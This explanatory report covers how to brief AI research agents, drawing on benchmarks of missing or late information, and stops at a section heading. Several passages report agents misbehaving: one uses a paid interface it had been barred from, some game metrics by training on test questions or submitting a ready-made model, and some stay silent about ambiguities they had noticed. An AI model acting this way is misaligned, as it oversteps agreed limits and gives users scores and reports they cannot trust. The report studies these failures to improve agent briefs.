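# How to brief an AI research agent: context, goals and reasons

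## What is a brief for a research agent, and what counts as drift?

An AI research agent is a language model that works through a research task on its own, for hours or sometimes days. It searches the literature, writes and runs code, analyses data and reports what it finds. The brief is everything a person tells the agent about the task before it starts, including any files the person tells it to read. A brief can be one sentence or many pages. It usually states the question, and it may also cover the purpose, the background, the limits on the work and the approaches that have already failed. The agent may work overnight with nobody watching, so a gap in the brief can waste many hours of computing before anyone notices.

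### How a research agent works

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is anything that the software around the model, known as the scaffold, can run on request, such as a web search or a command on a computer. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in more detail. The scaffold shows the model the text so far, and the model replies with a request to use a tool. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the text and shows the model the longer version. This repeats until the model stops or the time runs out.

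In one of their runs, Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one graphics processor (GPU) to make a small language model better at writing Python functions. No person intervened during the run. The agent tested the untrained model, which solved none of 20 sample problems. It then searched the web for training data, wrote a training script and started training on about 203,000 examples. That job timed out with four hours left. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, tracked down a missing file that had broken the test, and finished after 104 turns with a model that solved 37.3% of the problems.

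The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time, including the brief and everything since. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cloudflare's *Claude Fable 5*, a reference page for programmers, lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens for that model. An ordinary brief is far smaller than that, but logs, code and search results pile up over a long run, and Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the window fills. Near the limit, many scaffolds replace the history with a summary.

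Outside that window, the model has only the general knowledge it learned in training, such as how to fine-tune a language model and which mathematics tests researchers commonly use. Training does not cover the user's own situation, such as whether a colleague ran the same experiment last spring or which of two similarly named folders holds the clean data. The agent can find some of this by opening files or searching. For the rest, Thariq Shihipar writes in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model acts on its best guess about what the user wants, and a longer job involves more such guesses. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* compares the model to a "brilliant but new employee" who does not know how the office works. The comparison is useful, but a new employee can usually ask someone, while an agent on an overnight run often cannot.

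### What a brief contains

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) reproduces a real brief, which is quite short. The agent had to improve a set of stated metrics by designing, running and analysing experiments until time ran out. The brief pointed it to a task description, a paper, a code repository and a verified baseline. It also listed the resources (eight GPUs for twelve hours) and set rules, chiefly that the agent must not touch test data and must check every idea on the training data. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) ask for somewhat more in *The Agentic Researcher*, a guide for mathematicians and machine learning researchers. They want the research question, the tools and data, and any prior work, and found it especially useful to include working code and a write-up of approaches already tried.

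In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide the information in a task description more systematically. They examined 33 tasks in a simulated software company, noted which missing facts made agents fail or diverge, and identified four kinds of information: goal, constraint, input and context. Their tasks were office work, but the division also applies fairly well to research.

A researcher might ask an agent to "find out whether training a small language model on its own filtered answers makes it better at mathematics". This request identifies a common technique but leaves nearly everything else open. In the version of the technique that *LightReasoner* (2025) uses as a baseline, a model writes one solution to each training problem in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The researchers then train the model on only the solutions whose final answer is correct, which number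 between 4,000 and 7,000 depending on the model.

| Kind of information | What it settles | What the brief could add to the request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to deliver, and what counts as done | A comparison of the model before and after training, with a statement of how certain the difference is |
| Input | Which data, files, systems and sources to use | The name of the model, and the folder with the GSM8K training problems |
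| Constraint | Rules and limits that hold whatever route the agent takes | No solutions from any other model, no test problems in the training data, twelve GPU-hours |
| Context | Background that the agent needs in order to interpret the request | This model loses many marks for the format of its answers, whatever the quality of its arithmetic |

The categories overlap a little. A ban on other models' solutions is a constraint, but it also clarifies what "its own" means in the question.

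The context row matters because a model's score can depend heavily on the prompt format. Rank and colleagues tested four small untrained models on GSM8K, and the models averaged 20.4% with one format and 45.0% with another. An agent that didn't know this could train a model, see its score double and report a gain in mathematics when the model had mostly learned to format its answers properly. A careful agent might discover the problem unaided, but the one-sentence request gives it no reason to look. The asker may leave the fact out because it is so familiar. Shihipar's guide has a category for facts like this, which are so obvious to users that they would never write them down.

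A brief can also explain. Three kinds of explanation are worth keeping apart, because each could help, or fail to help, for different reasons.

A rationale is the reason for a particular instruction or step. Anthropic's standard example replaces an unexplained ban on ellipses with the explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce them. In the mathematics example, the asker might request three training runs with different random seeds "because we expect a gain smaller than the usual variation between runs".

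The larger goal is the purpose or decision that the research serves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers a template in which the user names the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do. Here the asker might add that the lab will use the answer to decide whether to pay for human-written solutions.

A record of past failures is more useful when it gives the reasons for them as well as the scores. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) notes that a score mixes the quality of an idea with the quality of its implementation, so a good idea can fail because of a missing import. Zimmer and colleagues saw an agent run out of memory and conclude that its method did not scale. When the agent looked more closely, it found one needlessly large matrix and replaced it, and the method then clearly beat the baseline. Telling an agent "We tried self-training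 in March and it didn't work" steers it away from the technique. If the asker adds that the filter had thrown out correct answers because it treated "12.0" and "12" as different, the agent has a reason to try the technique again.

### Four failures that people call drift

Strictly, drift is an agent's gradual departure during a run from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language model agents, uses roughly this definition. In everyday use, the word covers almost any run that produces a result the asker did not want. This broader meaning includes four different failures, and a brief affects each to a different degree.

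**Misreading the task from the start.** The agent takes "find out whether" to mean "make it happen" and spends the whole run pushing up the score. Or it overlooks "its own" and filters solutions that a stronger model wrote. Strictly speaking, this isn't drift, since the agent pursues the same goal throughout. This is the failure that a brief could most plausibly prevent, because the agent lacks information that the asker could have written down.

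**An agent can leave the goal gradually.** It starts on the right comparison, but the first trained model produces garbled text. The agent spends the afternoon on repairs, and by evening it is training on any data that yields readable answers, including other models' solutions. Rank and colleagues recorded something close to this. Their instructions barred agents from using OpenAI's paid interface for anything except the evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the ban and switched to open datasets. Around hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it used the interface to generate training data without mentioning the ban again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the context window.

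A clearer rule might not have helped in that case, since the agent had already restated it correctly. A brief can prevent this kind of departure only as long as it stays in view. It can also cause the problem. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal under pressure, but they often drifted when the researchers first gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Someone who pastes the log of a previous run into a brief may be taking that risk.

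**Settling into small refinements.** Suppose the first comparison shows a gain of two points, and the agent then spends forty runs adjusting the learning rate without ever trying a second model, a harder set of problems or a control group trained on unfiltered answers. Some research software has this tendency built in. Andrej Karpathy's AutoResearch has an agent edit a training script, run it for a fixed time and keep the change only if the score improves. *GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that this loop soon settles on one line of work and discards partly successful ideas that might have proved useful later. Agents with more freedom can behave similarly. In *PostTrainBench*, every agent relied mainly on one training method, and some wrote as many as ten versions of the same script.

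Refinement is sometimes useful. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 machine learning tasks. AutoResearch nearly tied for first place, with an average improvement of 0.192 against 0.193 for a far more elaborate system. It did well on tasks where small edits often helped and stalled where they seldom did. But if the research question is whether something is true, a fortieth adjustment to the learning rate adds very little to the answer.

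A brief has some effect here. Jeddi and colleagues instructed the agent in its prompt to keep several promising versions and alternate between them. With only this change, the agent beat the ordinary loop over 100 experiments and did about as well as a version in which a fixed program enforced the same policy. They tested this on a single task, so the evidence is encouraging but not conclusive.

In **metric gaming**, the agent raises the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. In the mathematics example, it could add the test problems to the training data. Real agents game metrics openly. In *PostTrainBench*, one agent loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times in its training data. Another submitted a ready-made model after failing to train its own.

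A brief looks weakest against metric gaming. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents data tasks that each contained an optional shortcut to a false high score. The agents gamed the metric in 60.2% of runs under a plain prompt, and in 54.0% when the prompt warned them against such shortcuts. The warning's effect varied widely, with GPT-5.4 improving by 24.4 percentage points and DeepSeek V4 Pro getting worse by 8.3. Newer models have since overtaken the ones all seven agents ran on, so the rates may be out of date. It seems more telling that most of the agents, in most of the runs where they cheated, had named the shortcut or questioned their own method, so they did not lack the information that a brief supplies. The set-up therefore has to protect against gaming as well. In *Automating ML for Science*, the test data was absent from the agent's computer, and only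 the operator could run the final evaluation.

These failures can follow one another in a single run. The final report may not show which came first, but the log is more likely to. If the plan from the first hour already addresses the wrong question, the brief is the likely cause. If the plan was sound but the work in hour seven no longer matches it, rewriting the question probably won't fix much.

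### Briefing and context engineering

Writing a brief is a smaller job than context engineering, Anthropic's term for managing everything the model sees throughout a run. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes the user's prompt as only a small part of what reaches the model. The rest includes standing instructions from the software, stored memories, guides that the agent loads when it needs them, and tool results added as the work goes on. A person writes the brief once, before the run starts, while context engineering continues at every step, and whoever builds the scaffold does most of it.

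Briefing and context engineering overlap when the context window fills up. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, then has the model summarise the history, keeping important decisions and unsolved bugs and dropping old tool output. It continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The asker decides whether the brief bans other models' solutions, but whether the summary keeps that ban depends largely on the scaffold. Zimmer and colleagues handle this by putting the project's instructions in a file that the agent rereads at the start of every session. The instructions are part of briefing, while having the agent reread them is context engineering.

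### Three grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about how to write a brief varies widely in strength. The best comes from controlled comparisons, in which researchers give the same agents the same tasks and change one thing in the brief. Prasad and colleagues tested their warning this way, running each version of the prompt ten times for every combination of task type and data size. Pu and colleagues deleted single pieces of information from complete task descriptions. Such results can still mislead when applied to other kinds of task. Pu and colleagues studied coding, office and tool-use tasks, and an agent that must have a file name to finish an office task may cope much better or much worse with a gap in an open research question.

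In an uncontrolled case study, Zimmer and colleagues drew up ten rules for research agents, each in response to a failure they had seen. The projects they describe include a session of more than twenty hours with over 40 documented experiments. They report that their agent stopped skipping steps it had announced once they added a rule about keeping promises. Their account is valuable because it comes from actual research, but other things may have changed between the earlier and later runs, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement the rule caused.

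Maker's advice is guidance that a model's developer publishes without supporting test results. Anthropic states, for instance, that Claude Fable 5 usually does better work if the user explains what a request is for, but gives no figures. Such advice is worth considering because developers see more of their models' behaviour than anyone else, though outsiders cannot check it. It may also apply to only one model. Anthropic tells users to test any technique described for a particular model before relying on it with another.

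## What does an agent lose when the brief leaves something out?

Most of what researchers know about gaps in a brief comes from controlled comparisons. They start with a task that agents can already do, remove one piece of information from its description or make it vaguer, and score the new attempts by the original standard. The drop in score measures how much that information helped.

### Deleting one fact at a time

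Pu and colleagues built their LHAW test set in this way. One of their tasks concerns the payroll of the simulated software company.

| Version | What the agent reads, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Complete | Go to the attendance folder. From the April attendance file and the PDF of salary rates, work out what each employee earned in total. Save a spreadsheet called april-payroll.xlsx with the columns Name and Total Earnings. |
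| After the deletion | Go to the attendance folder. Use the April attendance file and the PDF of salary rates. Save a spreadsheet called april-payroll.xlsx with the columns Name and Total Earnings. |

The shortened version still reads naturally, but the agent now has to infer the calculation from a column heading.

To choose what to delete, a language model reads the complete description, marks each fact in it, and scores the fact 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality and on guessability. Criticality is how badly the task goes wrong if the agent uses the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. A fact's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of an output file gets 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the task fails without it and no search would reveal it. The name of an input file gets 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent might find the file by listing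 the folder.

The model then deletes one or two high-priority facts and rewords the sentence to fit. Finally, agents attempt the shortened task several times and the researchers compare the results. They call a gap outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agents reliably succeed. Sometimes all the attempts agree on a sensible answer to a different question, for example when "find all users aged 18 to 34" has become "find all users". Pu and colleagues discard those cases because the task has changed.

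The final set has 285 shortened tasks, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas (use of many connected tools), TheAgentCompany (simulated office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). Up to five models from late 2025 made three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded.

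| Benchmark | Complete description | With a gap | With a gap, but able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

These averages depend on the mix of gaps, which the researchers chose. Among the tasks from MCP-Atlas, no model solved more than 14% of the outcome-critical ones, while every model solved at least 90% of the benign ones. The table therefore shows that some omissions make most attempts fail and others do little or no harm, but it doesn't show how often an omission in an ordinary brief does harm.

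The four kinds of information are also hard to rank. Missing constraints did the most damage, or tied for the most, in MCP-Atlas but the least in TheAgentCompany. In SWE-Bench Pro, missing goals did the most damage. Missing context hardly mattered in MCP-Atlas, although only a dozen tasks tested it.

### What questions recovered

The last column of the table shows results for agents that could ask a simulated user questions. The simulated user was a language model that knew the deleted facts and would discuss only those. Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss in MCP-Atlas and much less elsewhere. Pu and colleagues suspect that missing information can cause further errors once the work has begun, and that a later answer doesn't undo them.

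On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in only 11% of attempts and solved no more tasks than before, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%, slightly higher than with complete descriptions.

The agents' questions were often poor. A judge model reviewed every attempt in which an agent asked a question, and found badly built questions in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts and 97% of GPT-5.2's. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 also asked needless questions in 38% of these attempts. Faults were more common in failed attempts. For example, agents neglected to ask about something important in 26% of all the reviewed attempts and 48% of the failed ones.

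A sentence about the user's availability changed how many questions the agent asked. When the instructions described the user as sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they described a busy executive, it asked 124 and recovered less of the lost progress (16.7 percentage points instead of 25.6). Someone who is happy to be interrupted should probably say so in the brief.

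### Missing goals, missing context and missing rules

A single success score doesn't distinguish finishing the job from keeping to the rules, a difference that matters to anyone reading the results. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the two separately. It adapted 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting folder permissions, and used seven versions of each. One version was complete. In the other six, the goal, the context or the rules were either ambiguous or missing. Context here includes the input files, which Pu and colleagues count separately. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs.

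| Version of the task | Finished | Kept the rules | Did both | Tokens per run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
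| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Agents rarely finished without a clear goal. Some sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, but nobody replied, and a run that ended with a question counted as unfinished.

Poor context increased token use more than any other gap, adding about 67,000 tokens to the average run, and success still fell by more than 48 points. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at GLM-5.3 in one scaffold, on the tasks with complete records. The model consulted irrelevant sources in 75% of runs when the context was ambiguous and in about 1% when the description was complete. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know which of two folders holds the clean data may read both and then guess.

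When the description left out the rules, agents finished slightly more often than with the complete description, but every finished run broke a rule. One task was to find three meeting times and draft an invitation, and the complete description forbade opening certain protected files. An agent that opened them could still deliver good meeting times and a polite invitation, so only the log of its actions would show the breach.

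This makes a missing rule the hardest gap to notice. An agent without a goal usually delivers nothing or asks a question, and one without context runs up a large bill, but an agent missing a rule delivers what the asker expected. In the mathematics example from the previous section, if the brief doesn't ban test problems from the training data and the agent trains on them, the asker still gets a trained model, a score and a tidy report, and the score looks better because of the test problems.

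However, the zero in the table probably exaggerates the effect of leaving out the rule. In the meeting task, the version without the rule also told the agent to use any validation material that looked useful, and its tool descriptions no longer warned about protected credentials. These changes invited the breach, so a brief that only omitted the rule might do less damage. Each run was also limited to five minutes, so the exact figures may not apply to overnight research.

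Asking for clarification would have helped little when the brief left out the rules. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every request for clarification had restored the complete description, success would have risen by 24 points where the goal was missing, but by only about 3 where the rules were missing. An agent can see that it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about a ban it has never heard of.

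### A vague phrase can be worse than a gap

In AM-Bench, agents succeeded less often when information was missing than when it was ambiguous, and this held for all three kinds of information. Pu and colleagues found the opposite when they tried different ways of removing a fact from the office tasks. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the tasks when the fact was deleted and 19.2% when a vague phrase such as "the file" replaced it.

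The two results probably differ because the vague versions kept different amounts of information. The ambiguous versions in AM-Bench kept some of it. In the meeting task, for instance, the agent still read that it must not retrieve clearly secret material. A phrase like "the file" keeps none of the information and also hides that something is missing. Pu and colleagues suggest that such phrases lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas leaving the information out entirely gives them a chance to notice the gap.

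The estimates from AM-Bench fit this explanation. If every question had been answered, agents would have scored 5 points higher on tasks with a missing goal than on those with an ambiguous one, because they asked much more productive questions about missing goals. Someone who hasn't chosen a metric may therefore get better results by saying so than by asking for "a suitable metric", though neither experiment tested that wording.

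### Which facts matter most, and which ones people can supply

A brief cannot include everything, and too many instructions can also do harm, so it helps to know which facts to put in first. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig studied this for software repairs in *Asking What Matters* (2026). They rewrote each of 500 real bug reports three times to hide different kinds of information, then tested an agent on 700 of the rewritten reports. Its success rate fell from 43.8% with the full reports to 23.7% with the rewritten ones.

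They then estimated how much each kind of information contributed, using Shapley values. This method from game theory divides the credit for a result among several causes by averaging the difference each one makes when added to the possible combinations of the others. Information about the error itself, such as the message on the screen or the place where the program crashed, came first with a value of 0.183. Details of how to carry out the repair followed with 0.098, and software versions were third. A description of what the program should have done scored only 0.057. The order is tentative because the margins of error overlap and the results come from a single agent running on a fairly small open model.

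The study is more useful on what people can tell an agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the full bug report contained the answer, and only about 37% of GPT-5's questions were. The good questions asked for things a user could see or copy, such as the Python version, the error message, a ten-line script that reproduced the problem or a command's output, while the bad ones asked for the internal order of operations or what would happen after a redesign.

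The researchers trained a small model to ask relevant questions that users could answer. The agent solved 22.4% of the tasks without any questions and 36.8% with the small model's questions, which averaged 3.0 per task. GPT-5 asked more questions, 5.1 per task, but the agent did no better with them, solving 35.6%. When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions from the small model's training, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%.

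A researcher whose last training run crashed may not know why, but can paste the error message, the command and the software versions into the brief in about a minute, before anyone asks for them. "Training was unstable" takes nearly as long to write and gives the agent much less to work with.

### Tests on agents that do research and analysis

Data analysis is closer to research than payroll is, and gaps in its briefs have caused some of the failures that are hardest to notice. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) made it unclear either what an agent should predict or how its predictions would be scored. One task originally told the agent to predict the number of bicycles hired, in a column called "count". The researchers renamed that column "val_1", added a false but plausible column called "val_2" and told the agent to "predict value".

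Across 51 such tasks, five models built their predictions on the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. That is roughly what a coin toss would give, so the rate reveals little about the agents' skill. It is more revealing that the agents almost never told the user about the ambiguity, even when they had acknowledged it in their working notes. At most 4% of final answers flagged the choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.10 to 0.29. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.61 to 0.32, and a single well-answered question brought it back to 0.52. Hiding the scoring method on 61 other tasks lowered scores less, by 0.04 to 0.09.

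Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, ran a similar test on agents that search the literature and write long reports. To find out what people omit in practice, they collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers. In 176 cases, the researcher's final question added something missing from the first. The first version lacked the scope (such as a period, place or population) in 45% of these cases, the precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

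Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from nearly 900 open-ended research questions and gave them to three agents. When even one detail was missing, the reports met the asker's needs significantly less well. The agents searched more widely, taking fewer of their search terms from the question and more from what they had learned in training. But in the two agents whose citations the researchers checked, the share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A reader who checked every reference might therefore not notice that a report covered the wrong decade.

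Other experiments vary how much the agent learns about the method. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 numbers from a published study of immigration and support for social policy. They tested five levels of information, from the research question alone to the original code. With a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 68.6% of the numbers and Codex for 77.8%. When the agents also had the exact statistical model, both got more than 91% right.

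From the methods alone, the agents exactly matched about 1% or less of the published figures, but with the code they matched all of them. Alizadeh and colleagues traced much of the difference to four small decisions that the published paper never mentioned. One was how to treat the value 999,996 in the income data, which stood for "no answer". Different but reasonable choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. *Quantifying the Reconstructability of Astrophysical Methods with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit in astronomy. An outline of the algorithm rules out many wrong versions of a method, but it may still leave out calibration choices and software defaults. A brief therefore needs more detail if the asker wants the same numbers and not just the same conclusion.

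In Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026), in *SciResearch-Eval*, the agents designed their own experiments.

The task was to measure how well a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat, using a simulator that sometimes lacked part of the real physics. Each answer had to include a range that the agent was 95% sure contained the true value. The penalty was the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the true value, so a narrow range in the wrong place scored very badly.

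The researchers added one paragraph of advice to the instructions for three Claude 5.5 models. A warning to widen the ranges because the simulator might be wrong changed nothing. Scores improved when the paragraph described the method, which was to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate and rely on measurements taken there. The improvement was 2.5-fold for Opus, 1.8-fold for Haiku and 1.6-fold for Sonnet, and a fresh set of tasks gave similar results. The advice worked best when it could be followed with one action, such as heating the plate gently. It did not help with a hidden glued joint, which required the agent to reason about where in the plate the temperature dropped. The share of ranges that contained the true value hardly rose.

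Opus could also make up for the missing advice by itself. When it had no hint but a higher reasoning setting, its score improved 28-fold, although it wrote about 13 times as much text. A capable model can sometimes work out a method if it has enough time, but it couldn't work out through reasoning alone whether the asker meant "val_1" or "val_2".

### How far the results apply to open research

Most of these experiments scored coding, office or data tasks against a single right answer, so an agent that filled a gap differently lost marks even if its choice was reasonable. Stoisser and colleagues say that their "correct" column is only a scoring convention. In open research, a different reasonable choice might still produce something useful, and occasionally something better than the asker had in mind. The percentages therefore don't apply to open research, and neither does the ranking of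 which gaps hurt most, since it already changes from one benchmark to the next.

The distinction between what an agent can work out and what only the asker knows should also apply to open questions, because it doesn't depend on having a single right answer. Agents probably tend to guess without saying so on these questions too. Wen and colleagues saw agents fill gaps from their training when answering open questions.

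Pu and colleagues discarded 18 of their 233 candidate office tasks because the deletion had turned them into different but valid tasks. Research questions change into other valid questions very easily, so open research may be more exposed to this problem. If the words "its own" drop out of the mathematics question, the agent can spend the night testing whether a small model learns from a stronger model's answers. That is a reasonable experiment and the agent may do it well, but it doesn't answer the original question.

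## How late can missing information arrive?

Information missing from a brief can still reach the agent during the run if the asker remembers it or the agent asks for it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much it still helps at that point. Earlier experiments compared agents that could ask questions with agents that couldn't, but didn't control when the answer came.

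### Adding the fact partway through

The researchers ran 84 of the shortened tasks that Pu and colleagues had made from three benchmarks, each under seven conditions. In one, the agent read the complete description. In another, it read only the shortened description. In the remaining five, it read the shortened description and received the deleted fact 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through.

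The researchers set these points by counting how many actions the same model took on average with the complete description. If it took 20, the 50% message arrived at about the tenth action. The message read like an afterthought from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask questions, so the timing didn't depend on how well it noticed missing information. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks and DeepSeek V3.2 on one. Three attempts per condition made 6,048 runs in total.

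The score, pass@3, is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 40% of single attempts would score about 0.78 if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.6³), so someone who starts a single overnight run should expect a lower success rate than the figures below.

### Why late information should be worth less

Gulati and colleagues expected information to lose value because the agent has already acted without it. They define commitment, C(t), as the share of the actions up to time t that depended on the missing fact. VOI(t) is the value of the information at that time, meaning how much it improves the result. Their bound is:

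VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Late information is worth at most what it would have been worth at the start, multiplied by the share of the work that did not depend on it. Suppose stating the goal at the start would raise the chance of success from 40% to 80%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If three quarters of the agent's actions by midnight depended on a guess about the goal, a message at midnight could add at most 40 × 0.25 = 10 points. If only a quarter did, it could add up to 30.

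The formula is helpful as an intuition but too strict to take literally. It assumes the agent cannot undo its work, but it can often delete a script and start again. Also, if the first action depends on the goal, C(t) is already 1 and the bound gives the goal no value, even though the agent has lost only one step.

The researchers used the bound mainly to make predictions. They expected goals and background context to lose value quickly because almost every later action depends on them. Input information, such as a file's location, should lose value more slowly because agents can find some of it themselves. A late constraint might even disrupt the work, since the agent may have to repair what already breaks the rule.

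### What the runs showed

The table gives the pass@3 scores for two of the benchmarks. Each row averages over 18 to 31 combinations of task and model.

| Benchmark and missing information | Complete description | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
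| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On MCP-Atlas, providing the goal 10% of the way through a run worked almost as well as a complete description, but providing it at 70% worked no better than never providing it. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted a CSV table, but models that had to guess produced JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. A message at 10% fixed this. At 50%, two of three models had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had finished in the wrong format.

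On the same benchmark, input information seems to lose value more slowly, and the researchers conclude that it stays useful until about halfway. But the curve is flatter partly because there was less to gain. A goal that arrived 30% of the way through still delivered a quarter of its full benefit (10 points out of 40), while input that arrived then delivered an eighth (3 out of 24). On SWE-Bench Pro, goals held their value at least as well as inputs. The advice to settle goals immediately and let inputs wait therefore rests on fairly weak evidence from one benchmark.

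Gulati and colleagues' results don't support the claim in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. Across all the benchmarks and kinds of information, they report 22 scores for facts that arrived at 70% or 90%. Twelve of these were higher than the score with no clarification, four were equal and six were lower. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents scored 0.68 even when a constraint arrived at 90%, against 0.56 with no clarification.

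The samples are small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.39 means that 7 of 18 combinations succeeded instead of 14. Context on MCP-Atlas had only five combinations, so each one changed the score by 0.20. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents rarely succeeded even with complete descriptions, so timing could make little difference. After correction for multiple comparisons, the benefits were significant only for goals and constraints that arrived by the 30% point, and only where their absence had originally made every attempt fail.

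Delay increased wasted work on every benchmark. On TheAgentCompany, among the actions agents took before the message with the missing information, the share that didn't appear in runs with complete descriptions rose from 0% to 22%. The 22% is an upper limit on the waste, because an agent that explores a database while looking for the right table may learn something useful.

Someone who remembers a forgotten rule late in a run should therefore probably still send it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a feature that passes a correction to the model while it works and keeps what it has already completed. The percentages may not carry over to overnight research. MCP-Atlas runs took only 6 to 20 actions, whereas an agent that receives its goal 30% of the way through a twelve-hour run still has more than eight hours to start again.

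### Questions before the work and during it

When the agent has to ask for the information, a separate round of questions at the start seems to help a lot. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance site Upwork. A simulated client knew the full requirements. Two models tried every task under four conditions, and the table shows how often their software passed all the tests.

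| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time, mixed with coding | 26% | 13% |
| All questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

The agents did better when they had to ask all their questions before coding than when they could also ask along the way. Li and colleagues suggest that when answers arrive in the middle of the coding, an agent may confuse its old assumptions with the current requirements. The agents in the mixed condition could also have asked everything first, so part of the benefit may come from making them stop and ask. Both models in this comparison are small and cheap, and stronger ones might handle mixing questions with coding better. Across the nine models in the main experiment, agents typically stopped asking after they had fully obtained only 34% to 54% of the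 hidden requirements.

Research agents showed a somewhat different pattern. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) shortened 100 research questions and gave them to agents that search the web and write reports. A simulated user answered the agents' questions using a finished report as a guide, and a score out of 100 measured how closely each agent's report matched it. For 30 of the research questions, the researchers varied the stage at which two models could ask the simulated user for information.

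| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.7 | 53.5 |
| While planning | 75.8 | 62.3 |
| While researching | 75.3 | 57.7 |
| While writing | 74.3 | 55.2 |
| At every stage | 78.4 | 63.2 |

In IDRBench, planning was the best single stage for asking questions, although it allowed only one round and the research stage allowed three. Asking more questions later still helped, unlike in SWE-Clar. Searching may reveal choices that nobody could have foreseen, and a new search probably takes less work than rebuilding half-finished software. IDRBench's agents also decided at a fixed early point whether to ask, while agents in SWE-Clar's mixed condition had no such point. For open research, it seems sensible to settle what one can at the start and leave the agent a way to ask questions later.

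### Whether agents notice the gap

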